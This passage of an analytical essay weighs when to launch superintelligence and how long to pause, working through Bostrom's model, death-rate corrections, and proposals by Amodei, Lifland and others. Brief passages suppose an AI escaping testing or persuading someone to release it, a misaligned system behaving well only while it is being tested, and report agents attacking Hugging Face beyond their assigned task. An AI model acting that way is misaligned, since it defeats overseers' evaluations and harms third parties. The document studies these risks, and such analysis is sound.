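For the last row, Bostrom uses health economics studies, which typically find that the value of a life grows with its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. He uses 0.74, which makes people moderately cautious. But the studies asked about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same curve applies to lives lasting many centuries.

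Even with this caution, the model's recommended launch dates carry risks that many people would find alarming. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the recommended launch comes when there is still a 21 per cent chance that everyone dies. The risk at launch is small only if progress is much faster. At 50 per cent a year, the launch comes after 3.6 years, with a remaining risk of about 4 per cent.

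### Build it quickly, then pause

So far the model assumes that anyone could launch superintelligence today and that research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom replaces these assumptions with two phases. In the first, nobody can build the system yet, so safety researchers have to work on theory and weaker systems. In the second, the system exists but its developers have not deployed it widely.

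He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second phase, because researchers could examine the actual system, test it under restrictions, increase its abilities slowly, and use it to help with their own work. In his main scenarios, safety research reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 or 10 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent after that. Nearly half the risk present at the start of the phase would be gone after about 16 months.

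Suppose the system will arrive in five years, the risk today is 50 per cent, and research reduces it by 5 per cent a year until then. The risk on arrival would be about 39 per cent. Under the model, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 20 per cent, and then launch. Across a wide range of starting risks, the best pause lasts between a few months and about six years.

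Those pause lengths come largely from the assumed timetable. The fast stages end after 0.3 and 1.3 years, and the slower one ends after 6.3. Of the 44 pauses in the table for these scenarios, 32 end at one of those three points. The model shows convincingly that it is best to end a pause when progress slows, but it cannot show when that will happen. If the fast stages lasted five years in total instead of 1.3, many of the pauses would be much longer.

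The two phases also give a reason to hurry before the pause. Suppose the system is 20 years away by default, the risk is 50 per cent, and progress until then is 5 per cent a year. If developers could build the system immediately, the best policy in the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. If they waited the 20 years and then took the model's optimal pause, the risk would be about 10 per cent. On the existing-people view, as modelled, the extra danger is worth accepting because so many people would die in those two decades.

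Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is right about the first half of thephrase, since in the model it is often best to reach the dangerous stage sooner than we otherwise would. The second half advises stopping when stopping does the most good, which people who want a pause should also welcome.

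The plan works only if developers can stop. A reader compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The plan also assumes that a finished system is safe to study. If the system could escape during tests or persuade someone to release it, the danger would begin when developers switched it on, and some of the supposed safety gains would come too late.

Conditions might also get worse during the pause. Systems slightly short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or start wars. In one scenario where the system already exists, if the death rate doubled when the second phase began, the pause would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 80 per cent. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, it would stay at 1.3 years, because the burst of progress would still be worth waiting for.

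### Let the test results decide

People will not know the launch risk in advance. In the last version of the model, it is equally likely to be any of the seven values from 1 to 99 per cent that Bostrom uses in his tables. Developers run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. After each result, they revise their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working. The optimal strategy in the model is therefore a policy based on test results instead of a fixed launch date.

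In one scenario where the system already exists, launch with tests comes after an average of 1.4 years if the true starting risk was 1 per cent, and 8.9 years if it was 99 per cent. A fixed launch date would be the same in both cases. Without tests, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years and the average risk at launch is 22.9 per cent. With tests, the average wait is about 5 years and the risk is 20.6 per cent.

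Testing can make the launch riskier. In a similar scenario with faster progress in later years, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Existing people still benefit, because good test results allow an earlier launch. On the cosmic-stakes view, this would be a loss, since two years of delay matter very little. Someone who holds that view would favour running the same tests but demanding better results before a launch.

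The model also assumes that each test provides independent evidence. A misaligned system might recognise tests and behave well until its developers deployed it. Ten passes would then be little better evidence of safety than one, and a policy of launching after repeated passes would lead to launching too soon. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

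### The same calculation on the cosmic-stakes view

Bostrom postponed his analysis from the impersonal perspective and warns that it "might never get done". A copy of the paper from August 2026 was still version 1.0. But he cites a minimalist model by Binder (2021) in a footnote, which we can compare with his own.

Binder's model maximises the chance that humanity survives to reach a good future. Each year of waiting raises the chance that a launch succeeds but exposes humanity to the background extinction risk, *d*. It is best to wait for as long as the proportional rise in the chance of success is greater than *d*. With the same smoothly falling launch risk, waiting stops paying when that risk reaches:

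*p** = *d*/(*d* + *r*)

This is Bostrom's formula with *d* in place of *m*₀ and no deaths after a successful launch. If the background extinction risk is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years without superintelligence, while the average person can expect to live another 40. In the surgery analogy, the patient is now humanity, which has time to wait for a better surgeon.

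The next table applies both formulas to a starting risk of 50 per cent, with *d* at 0.1 per cent. Neither author makes this comparison. The value of *d* is a guess, but it is roughly in line with Toby Ord's estimates for risks other than AI, which total a little under 10 per cent for a century.

| Safety progress per year | Existing-people view: launch when risk is | Wait | Cosmic-stakes view: launch when risk is | Wait |
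| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | 9% | 170 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 0.14% | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 0.04% | 3.1 years |

With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent, the best wait is 8 months on the person-affecting view and 29 years on the cosmic-stakes view. The gap is large when safety research is slow and almost disappears when it is fast, so two people who differ about future generations might agree on a launch date if both were very optimistic about safety research. If progress stopped, both formulas would favour launching at once, because waiting would add deaths or background risk without improving safety.

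The cosmic-stakes answer depends heavily on *d*, as the following figures for 10 per cent safety progress show.

| Background extinction risk per year | Launch when risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |

The two views would recommend the same date only if *d* were about 2.4 per cent a year, which would give humanity about a 9 per cent chance of surviving the next century without superintelligence. Someone that pessimistic about other dangers should want to hurry on either view. A smaller rise in *d* could still greatly shorten the cosmic-stakes wait. If AI-designed weapons raised *d* from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent would fall from 38 to 17 years.

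These tables probably make the views look closer than they are, because they use the same starting risk for both, which leaves out takeovers that spare people. Suppose a launch today had a 50 per cent chance of ending in takeover, and the AIs would kill everyone in half of those cases. Existing people would then face a 25 per cent risk of death, and the best wait on the person-affecting view would be less than three years at 10 per cent progress. On the cosmic-stakes view, the risk would still be 50 per cent and the best wait would be 38 years.

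Launch risk may instead fall linearly. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that superintelligence created at the time would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would remove about one percentage point. He expects progress to slow as researchers use up the easiest problems, but also to speed up as more researchers join the field and their work becomes more relevant to the final design as it becomes clearer. He thinks these effects might roughly cancel out, so that the risk would reach zero after about 50 years.

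McAleese's rule is that humanity should hurry only if a year's delay carries more than about a 1 per cent existential risk from other sources. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 per cent a year. Technological dangers add much more, but at 0.1 per cent a year they would still not justify hurrying.

His rule favours speed slightly too much, because if humanity dies while waiting, it loses only the chance that the launch would have gone well. At a launch risk of 50 per cent, background extinction risk would have to exceed 2 per cent a year to justify hurrying, and this threshold falls towards 1 per cent as the launch gets safer. With *d* at 0.1 per cent, the best choice on the cosmic-stakes view would therefore be to wait almost the full 50 years. Applying Bostrom's death rates to the same straight line would favour launching immediately.

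### The cost of a compromise

Someone who gives weight to both views can look for a launch date that isn't terrible on either. For example, the starting risk might be 50 per cent, with 10 per cent safety progress and a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent.

| Launch date | Average remaining life of people now alive | Chance of a successful launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 700 years | 50% |
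| In 9.4 years | 910 years | 81% |
| In 20 years | 810 years | 92% |
| In 38 years | 560 years | 95% |

Delaying launch from the date that is best on the existing-people view to 20 years from now reduces people's life expectancy by about a tenth and raises the chance of a successful launch by 11 percentage points. Waiting another 18 years raises that chance by only 3 more points and reduces life expectancy by a further 250 years. In a moral parliament, the delegates for the two views should find a date near the middle of this range fairly easy to accept.

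A reader of Bostrom's paper made a similar calculation for a 20 per cent starting risk. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the best launch date would move from 8 months away to 11 years away. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent. If they would give up half, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

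The loss of 100 years out of 1,000 looks small because the model starts with so many years. Nearly all of that loss falls on people who die before the launch and so lose everything they might have gained, which is why a person of 85 would probably not regard it as losing a tenth of her life.

### How many people would die while waiting?

The recommended launch dates depend on how quickly people die before the launch, and the model's rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high for this purpose. At that rate, about 205 million of today's 8.2 billion people would die in the next 12 months. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent, which is less than a third of the model's rate.

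The rate of 2.5 per cent assumes that a person's chance of death never changes, though for most people it is low now and will rise steeply as they age. This simplification doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on the average, but it does affect timing, which depends on how many people will die in the next few years. The model implies that 22 per cent of existing people will die within a decade, when the true figure is probably about 9 per cent.

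With a constant annual death rate of 0.76 per cent, the wait for a starting risk of 20 per cent rises from 8 months to about 11 years. This overcorrects because it ignores how today's population will age. For a better estimate, we can start the death rate at 0.76 per cent and raise it by 3.7 per cent of itself each year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years. The table assumes 10 per cent safety progress and no discount.

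| Starting risk | Constant 2.5% death rate | Constant 0.76% | 0.76%, rising with age | Cosmic-stakes view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 15 years | 38 years |

The existing-people view still favours an earlier launch than the cosmic-stakes view, but it no longer recommends launching within a year at a 20 per cent risk. The change is smaller if life after the launch would be twice as good and people discount the future by 3 per cent. The recommended wait then rises from nothing to about two years at a 20 per cent risk, and from about seven years to about ten at a 50 per cent risk.

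The more realistic death rate weakens the case for speeding up development more. In the earlier example, where superintelligence was 20 years away, building it at once and pausing briefly gave people about 1,000 years of life on average, while waiting for the default date gave them 760. With the more realistic death rate, these averages are about 1,025 and 1,005 years. Counting only years of life, existing people would gain almost nothing from a rush that raised the risk of extinction from 10 to 26 per cent. If life after the launch would be much better, they would still have some reason to hurry.

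The correction also changes the answer for McAleese's straight line. Existing people should wait about 19 years, until the risk is close to 30 per cent, instead of launching immediately at a 50 per cent risk.

No one in the comments on the paper's online version seems to have raised this mismatch, and Bostrom has not addressed it there. He advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and some of his general conclusions still hold. Very fast and very slow progress still favour an early launch, and a pause is still most useful when research is advancing fastest. But on his own assumptions about longevity, "swift to harbor" is much weaker advice when the calculation uses actual death rates.

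## Whether to pause, for how long and by whose authority

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, postponing it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths. Each percentage point of launch risk, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, adds 82 million expected deaths. On the existing-people view, a one-year pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers launch risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

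The true figure is lower, because people who die during the pause might not have survived the launch either. If launch risk is *p* and a share *m* of people die each year, the pause breaks even when it lowers the risk by about *m* × (1 − *p*). The required reduction is 0.61 percentage points if launch risk is 20 per cent and 0.38 percentage points if it is 50 per cent.

On the cosmic-stakes view, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the existential risk from launching AI by more than the background extinction risk during that year. If that background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the pause must cut launch risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. The loss from starting a year late adds almost nothing to this threshold. Bostrom argued in 2003 that one percentage point of existential risk is worth 10 million years of delay, which makes one year worth a ten-millionth of a point. The two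 views then disagree about a one-year pause only if it would cut launch risk by between 0.1 and 0.76 points. Above that range both favour the pause, so people who expect it to remove two or three points don't need to settle whose lives count.

### What a year's delay would cost the living

The figure of 0.76 points holds only if superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die. According to OpenAI, cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide. If superintelligence cured these diseases but did nothing about infections, accidents and wars, the figure would fall to 0.56.

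Slow clinical trials would do little to change the harm from a pause. OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. If every cure reached patients 7.5 years after the launch, a pause would make no difference to people dying this year, because the cures would come too late for them anyway. But a one-year pause would still delay the cures by a year, and the people who died in that extra year would lose just as much. There would be slightly more of them, because today's population will be older by then.

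The break-even figure falls if the slow parts of medicine can continue during the pause. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, who expects bottlenecks wherever AI needs data that researchers cannot produce at scale. Much of that data comes from living animals. If scientists kept collecting it and running trials, a year's pause might delay cures by only three months, and the break-even figure would be 0.19 points.

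Barnett doubts that medicine could keep advancing this way. He expects specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to do much less for health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argues that more medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because other industries had to exist first, including large plants for liquefying helium. If he is right, the systems governments would most want to hold back are also the ones that would do the most to cure people.

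Cures might also reach only some of those who need them. Piper (2023) notes in *The costs of caution* that five million families a year bury a child under five, and doctors already know how to prevent or treat many of the diseases responsible. If only one dying person in ten received the new treatments, a year's pause would lead to 6.2 million additional deaths and the figure would be 0.08 points.

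If we counted years of life instead of lives, it would fall only to 0.60. Nearly all the extra years would belong to the lucky tenth, who would lose them whether they died while waiting or in a failed launch. The other nine-tenths have nothing to gain from an early launch, so they would benefit from any pause that lowers the risk.

The table lists these figures and includes a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to each life. In that case, someone who died during the pause would lose 20 years, while the average person killed by the launch would lose 60. All the figures assume a low launch risk.

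| What superintelligence would do for existing people | Risk reduction that justifies a one-year pause |
| --- | --- |
| Save everyone who would otherwise die | 0.76 points |
| Cure only noncommunicable diseases | 0.56 points |
| Save everyone, but the pause delays cures by only three months | 0.19 points |
| Add 20 years to each life | 0.25 points |
| Reach one person in ten, counting lives | 0.08 points |
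| Reach one person in ten, counting years | 0.60 points |

### Piper and Barnett on the cost of caution

Piper, a journalist, wrote her essay to answer a man who asked on Twitter how people with terminal illnesses were supposed to wait out a moratorium. She thought his objection deserved a full discussion. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and she expected advanced AI to do the work of hundreds of millions of better ones. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect that there is a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

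In an essay first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Piper wrote that her grandparents were in their nineties and that hurrying AI development might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted development to slow down, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. In another post on the blog, she wrote that the most important time to pause is just before training a model able to replace humans entirely. By March 2026 she was less sure that the benefits were close, and in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* (Piper, 2026) she asked where the promised scientific progress was.

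Barnett counts the same deaths but favours acceleration. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. That estimate is rather high, since about 740 million of the people now alive would probably die in that decade, but a one-point cut in risk would save only 82 million of them in expectation. Both of his verdicts are correct on the existing-people view if superintelligence would have saved the people who died during the delay.

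One of his critics objected that hardly anyone proposes a trade as poor as the second. The critic thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily halve the risk. At today's rate, about 310 million people, or 3.8 per cent of everyone alive, would die during a five-year pause. If the pause cut launch risk from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, launching after it would leave 7.1 billion survivors on average, compared with 6.6 billion if the launch went ahead at once.

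The pause looks worse if the initial launch risk is low. Halving a 5 per cent risk saves about 200 million people in expectation, fewer than would die during the pause. The next table gives the launch risk above which a five-year pause is worthwhile, counting lives and, for the cosmic-stakes view, keeping background extinction risk at 0.1 per cent a year.

| The pause cuts launch risk by | Existing-people view: pause if the risk is above | Cosmic-stakes view: pause if the risk is above |
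| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth | 28% | 5% |
| A quarter | 14% | 2% |
| Half | 7% | 1% |

If a pause would halve the risk, the two views conflict only when the launch risk is between 1 and 7 per cent. Barnett and his critic disagree mostly about which row of the table is realistic and how high the initial risk is. Barnett believes that the risk is very low and that a pause would hardly change it. A believer in cosmic stakes who agreed with him on both points would have little reason to pause. If Barnett accepted his critic's numbers, he should, by his own method, support a five-year pause.

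His main evidence comes from older technologies. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. Halting development mostly interrupts this process. This is a good reason to keep using and studying weaker systems. It is a weaker reason to hurry the launch of superintelligence, because engineers can investigate a plane crash and change the next plane, but nobody would be left to learn from a launch that killed everyone.

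Barnett also sees no evidence that today's models are only pretending to be well behaved. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task. Developers can learn from the incident, as Barnett would expect, but it also means that good behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how agents will behave when working on their own.

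He separately challenges people who want to pause for the sake of the distant future to show that a pause would permanently improve that future, not merely postpone the same handover to AIs. On the existing-people view, a safer launch is worth having even if its effects fade after a few centuries, but on the cosmic-stakes view they have to last. Preventing extinction clearly has a lasting effect, but giving the first superintelligence better values might not, if later systems drift away from them.

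Part of the dispute is moral, even among people who count only the living. Some of Barnett's readers deny that a pause harms the sick. They compare it to a scientist retiring a year before finding a cure for cancer, which they say doesn't harm patients the way a factory that gives people cancer does. If killing a person were ten times as bad as failing to save one, a one-year pause would have to lower launch risk by only 0.08 points. Barnett answers that a law against AI development is like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. His answer has some force against a government ban, but none against a company that chooses to hold back its own system, because the company coerces nobody.

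### How long a pause could be worth having

A pause cannot remove more risk than there was at the start, so it can last only so long before the people it was meant to protect would have been better off without it. The table gives that limit for a pause that makes the launch perfectly safe, assuming that death rates rise as today's population ages, survivors live another 1,400 years, and background extinction risk is again 0.1 per cent a year.

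| Launch risk today | Longest worthwhile pause, existing-people view | Longest worthwhile pause, cosmic-stakes view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.4 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 6.5 years | 51 years |
| 10% | 12 years | 105 years |
| 20% | 21 years | 223 years |
| 50% | 41 years | 693 years |

These are upper limits, and the best pause is usually much shorter, because research removes the easiest risks first. But they still rule out some proposals. About a third of the people now alive would die during a 30-year pause. Even if the eventual launch were completely safe, such a pause could be worthwhile on the existing-people view only if launch risk today were at least about a third. On the cosmic-stakes view, the same pause would mean losing about 3 per cent of the future, which many people would readily accept.

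A permanent ban is bad on both views unless the danger is extreme and no research can reduce it. It is bad on the person-affecting view because people now alive would die at roughly the usual ages, and on the cosmic-stakes view because humanity might never reach most of its possible future without superintelligence. A 100-year ban would be hardly better than a permanent one for people now alive, since almost none of them would live to see it end. It would lose about 10 per cent of the future, but could be an excellent policy on the cosmic-stakes view if it reduced launch risk by much more than ten percentage points.

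### Who would do the pausing

Bostrom compares three ways to pause AI development. A leading developer could use up some of its lead over competitors, a government could impose a moratorium, or several governments could agree on a ban. He finds the first relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up.

A pause can also reduce risk substantially if it comes at the right moment. At the rate of safety progress that Bostrom assumes just after the system exists, a developer could use a lead of three and a half months to cut a 20 per cent risk to about 14 per cent. A cut of 0.2 percentage points would be enough to make the wait worthwhile for existing people. Both views therefore favour this pause by a wide margin if Bostrom's guess about the pace of research is even roughly right.

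He thinks current leads are a few months long and that it is unclear who is ahead. In his own model, the best pause is often longer than a year, and on the cosmic-stakes view it is usually much longer. So on either view, the leading developer may have to persuade its rivals to stop too, or governments may have to force them to.

A government can impose a longer pause, but it may make the pause too long or exempt its own armed forces. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian companies to the military, where there would be less openness, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety research. The exemption might also help people planning a coup. He expects a moratorium to end sooner if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead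 allow development once a system meets safety standards, though he thinks it would struggle to write the standards precisely enough.

An international ban with inspections could end the military exemption, but if it lasted longer than necessary, there would be no country where development could continue. Bostrom also suggests a more limited pause, in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. This would suit someone with an existing-people view better than an open-ended ban because the agreement sets an end date.

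He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could go wrong. The most serious for existing people is that a short pause never ends. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer at the edge of cold water, who decides "not today" and then decides the same thing the next day. The pause could keep being extended even if nobody was inconsistent. If the people with influence are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group will have its own reasons to wait a few decades. Someone with a cosmic-stakes view can tolerate a long delay but not a permanent one.

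Pausing too early would also hurt existing people most. Each year 0.76 per cent of them would die while researchers worked without the system they most needed to study. Bostrom adds that the public might decide the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good. Anyone who cares about launch risk has reason to fear that refusal, whichever view they hold.

A pause could fail in two other ways that could make the eventual launch more dangerous. Work might move to secret programmes or to less careful countries. That might not delay the launch, in which case existing people would face a higher risk but would not die waiting for cures. Alternatively, chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that developers made a sudden leap when it ended. Existing people would then have to wait for cures and also face a riskier launch.

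A global system for enforcing the ban might become a tyranny. People now alive would have worse lives for as long as it lasted. On the cosmic-stakes view, even a few per cent chance of a permanent tyranny could cancel the benefit of the pause. People who hold that view also want the longest pause, so they have to trust the enforcers for longer than others would.

### What people have proposed and done

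The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The last two provisions would reduce the danger of a sudden leap after the ban. Bostrom notes that the treaty has no time limit, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition. Such people might take 25 years to be born, grow up and train, and more than a quarter of everyone now alive would be dead by then.

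The loss of cures during a ban matters relatively little if the danger is as great as the treaty's proponents estimate. If launch risk is 99 per cent, hardly any of the people who die while waiting would have survived the launch, so a one-year pause would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10 per cent, a ban of more than 12 years would leave existing people worse off. The treaty's treatment of lost cures is therefore reasonable only for someone who shares its proponents' pessimism or cares mainly about future generations.

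The best-known earlier proposal, a 2023 open letter signed by Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, was far more modest. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. For existing people, a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it reduced risk by about 0.38 percentage points. Amodei did not sign. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he explained that the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. If so, studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems.

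By September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind about the timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives more space to the benefits lost by slowing down than most people who favor it do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but still concludes that developers must improve their models more slowly.

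He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how he hopes to gain that time. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek a global arrangement. He does not want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies.

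An Anthropic researcher who resigned that month put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. If launch risk is 10 per cent, a two-year delay is worthwhile for existing people if it brings the risk below about 8.6 per cent, and a slowdown that "greatly" reduced the risk would easily do that. But if launch risk were only 1 per cent, even removing it completely would not make up for the deaths that occur during a two-year delay. Amodei's argument therefore does not need to appeal to future generations if the danger is as serious as he now seems to believe.

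The companies' own pauses have been much shorter. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. About 2.5 million people die worldwide in that time. If the pause delayed superintelligence by two weeks, it needed to lower launch risk by only about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile for existing people. It may well not have delayed superintelligence at all. OpenAI also reportedly held back its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place.

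In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make. Anthropic also made a first commitment to slow down. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable.

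Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost lost for words at how little Anthropic is willing to slow down. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach the level he fears. Six waiting periods of 14 days would add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter of the delays that Amodei had said would be valuable.

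Anthropic calls the waiting period a small first step and an experiment. The rule also does existing people very little harm, since it restricts only research into new AI capabilities, and doctors and biologists could use the new model in the meantime. For the same reason, someone who believes the stakes are cosmic would find it hard to see why the period should be 14 days and not several months.

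Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. Lifland (2026) disputes the last reason in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, and believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

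He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. This plan addresses one of Bostrom's worries, because the pause has a purpose from the start and would end if talks failed. If the plan succeeded, the delay would still be a serious loss for existing people. A ten-year slowdown could be worthwhile for them only if launch risk today were at least about 8 per cent.

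In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi also doubts that good practice and moderate caution would make the risks very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he and Lifland are right, the extra year or two would mostly delay the danger, and both views would favour a longer pause. Someone who counts only existing people could reasonably settle for the extra year or two if Amodei is right.

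The most powerful opponents of a slowdown have argued about international competition. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Neither objection concerns the people who would die waiting for cures, and both would still apply to a pause that caused no deaths.

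## How much to spend on reducing the risk

Safety research can go ahead while AI development continues, so unlike a pause, it doesn't make existing people wait for cures. Both views therefore favour funding it as long as it removes enough risk to be worth the money. They disagree about how much is enough, because the cosmic-stakes view puts a far higher value on each percentage point of risk removed.

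### The price of preventing one death

Governments have to decide how much to pay for safety when they redesign a road or regulate a chemical. Many use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current American figure. The department adjusts it each year for prices and real incomes.

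Economists get such figures by asking people what they would pay to lower their risk of death, or by measuring how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. The result describes how people trade money against small risks, not against certain death, which hardly anyone would accept for $14.2 million.

### A case that ignores future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17 per cent chance of at least one such disaster, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying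 in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 Americans in expectation. To be cautious, they value each life at $7 million and discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year for a decade. The programme is still worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so it is worth $517 billion to them alone.

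The case for the programme is weaker under the thresholds common in medicine. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good it is to live, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, an older threshold that American researchers still cite, the benefit is about half the cost. But Shulman and Thornley think the programme is more likely to reduce the risk by 0.5 points, in which case the benefit exceeds the cost at both thresholds.

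AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the budget, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify that spending. Based on the $517 billion figure, it would be worth its cost to living Americans if it reduced the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

Shulman and Thornley object that the cosmic-stakes argument supports far too much spending. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad in moral terms, a government should make extreme sacrifices for a minuscule reduction in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers large salaries to stay away from mildly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave. They think such a government would quickly lose most of its voters. Americans ranked extinction risk sixth out of eight issues in the survey by Coleman and colleagues,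 which suggests that Shulman and Thornley are right.

They also argue that people who care about the distant future would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would already justify funding the best projects. Each further project does less good. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread, and a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation if it does. The overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and better monitoring might halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

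This argument is convincing for vaccines and monitoring but less so for AI, where delay may reduce the risk more than money can. In the earlier example with a 50 per cent starting risk, launching on the best date for existing people, 28 years before the best date on the cosmic-stakes view, lowered the chance of success by 14 percentage points. That is a large loss on the cosmic-stakes view, but the longer wait would fail any cost-benefit test that counts the deaths of people waiting for cures.

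Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to give for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. If each American would contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

### Jones's model of safety spending

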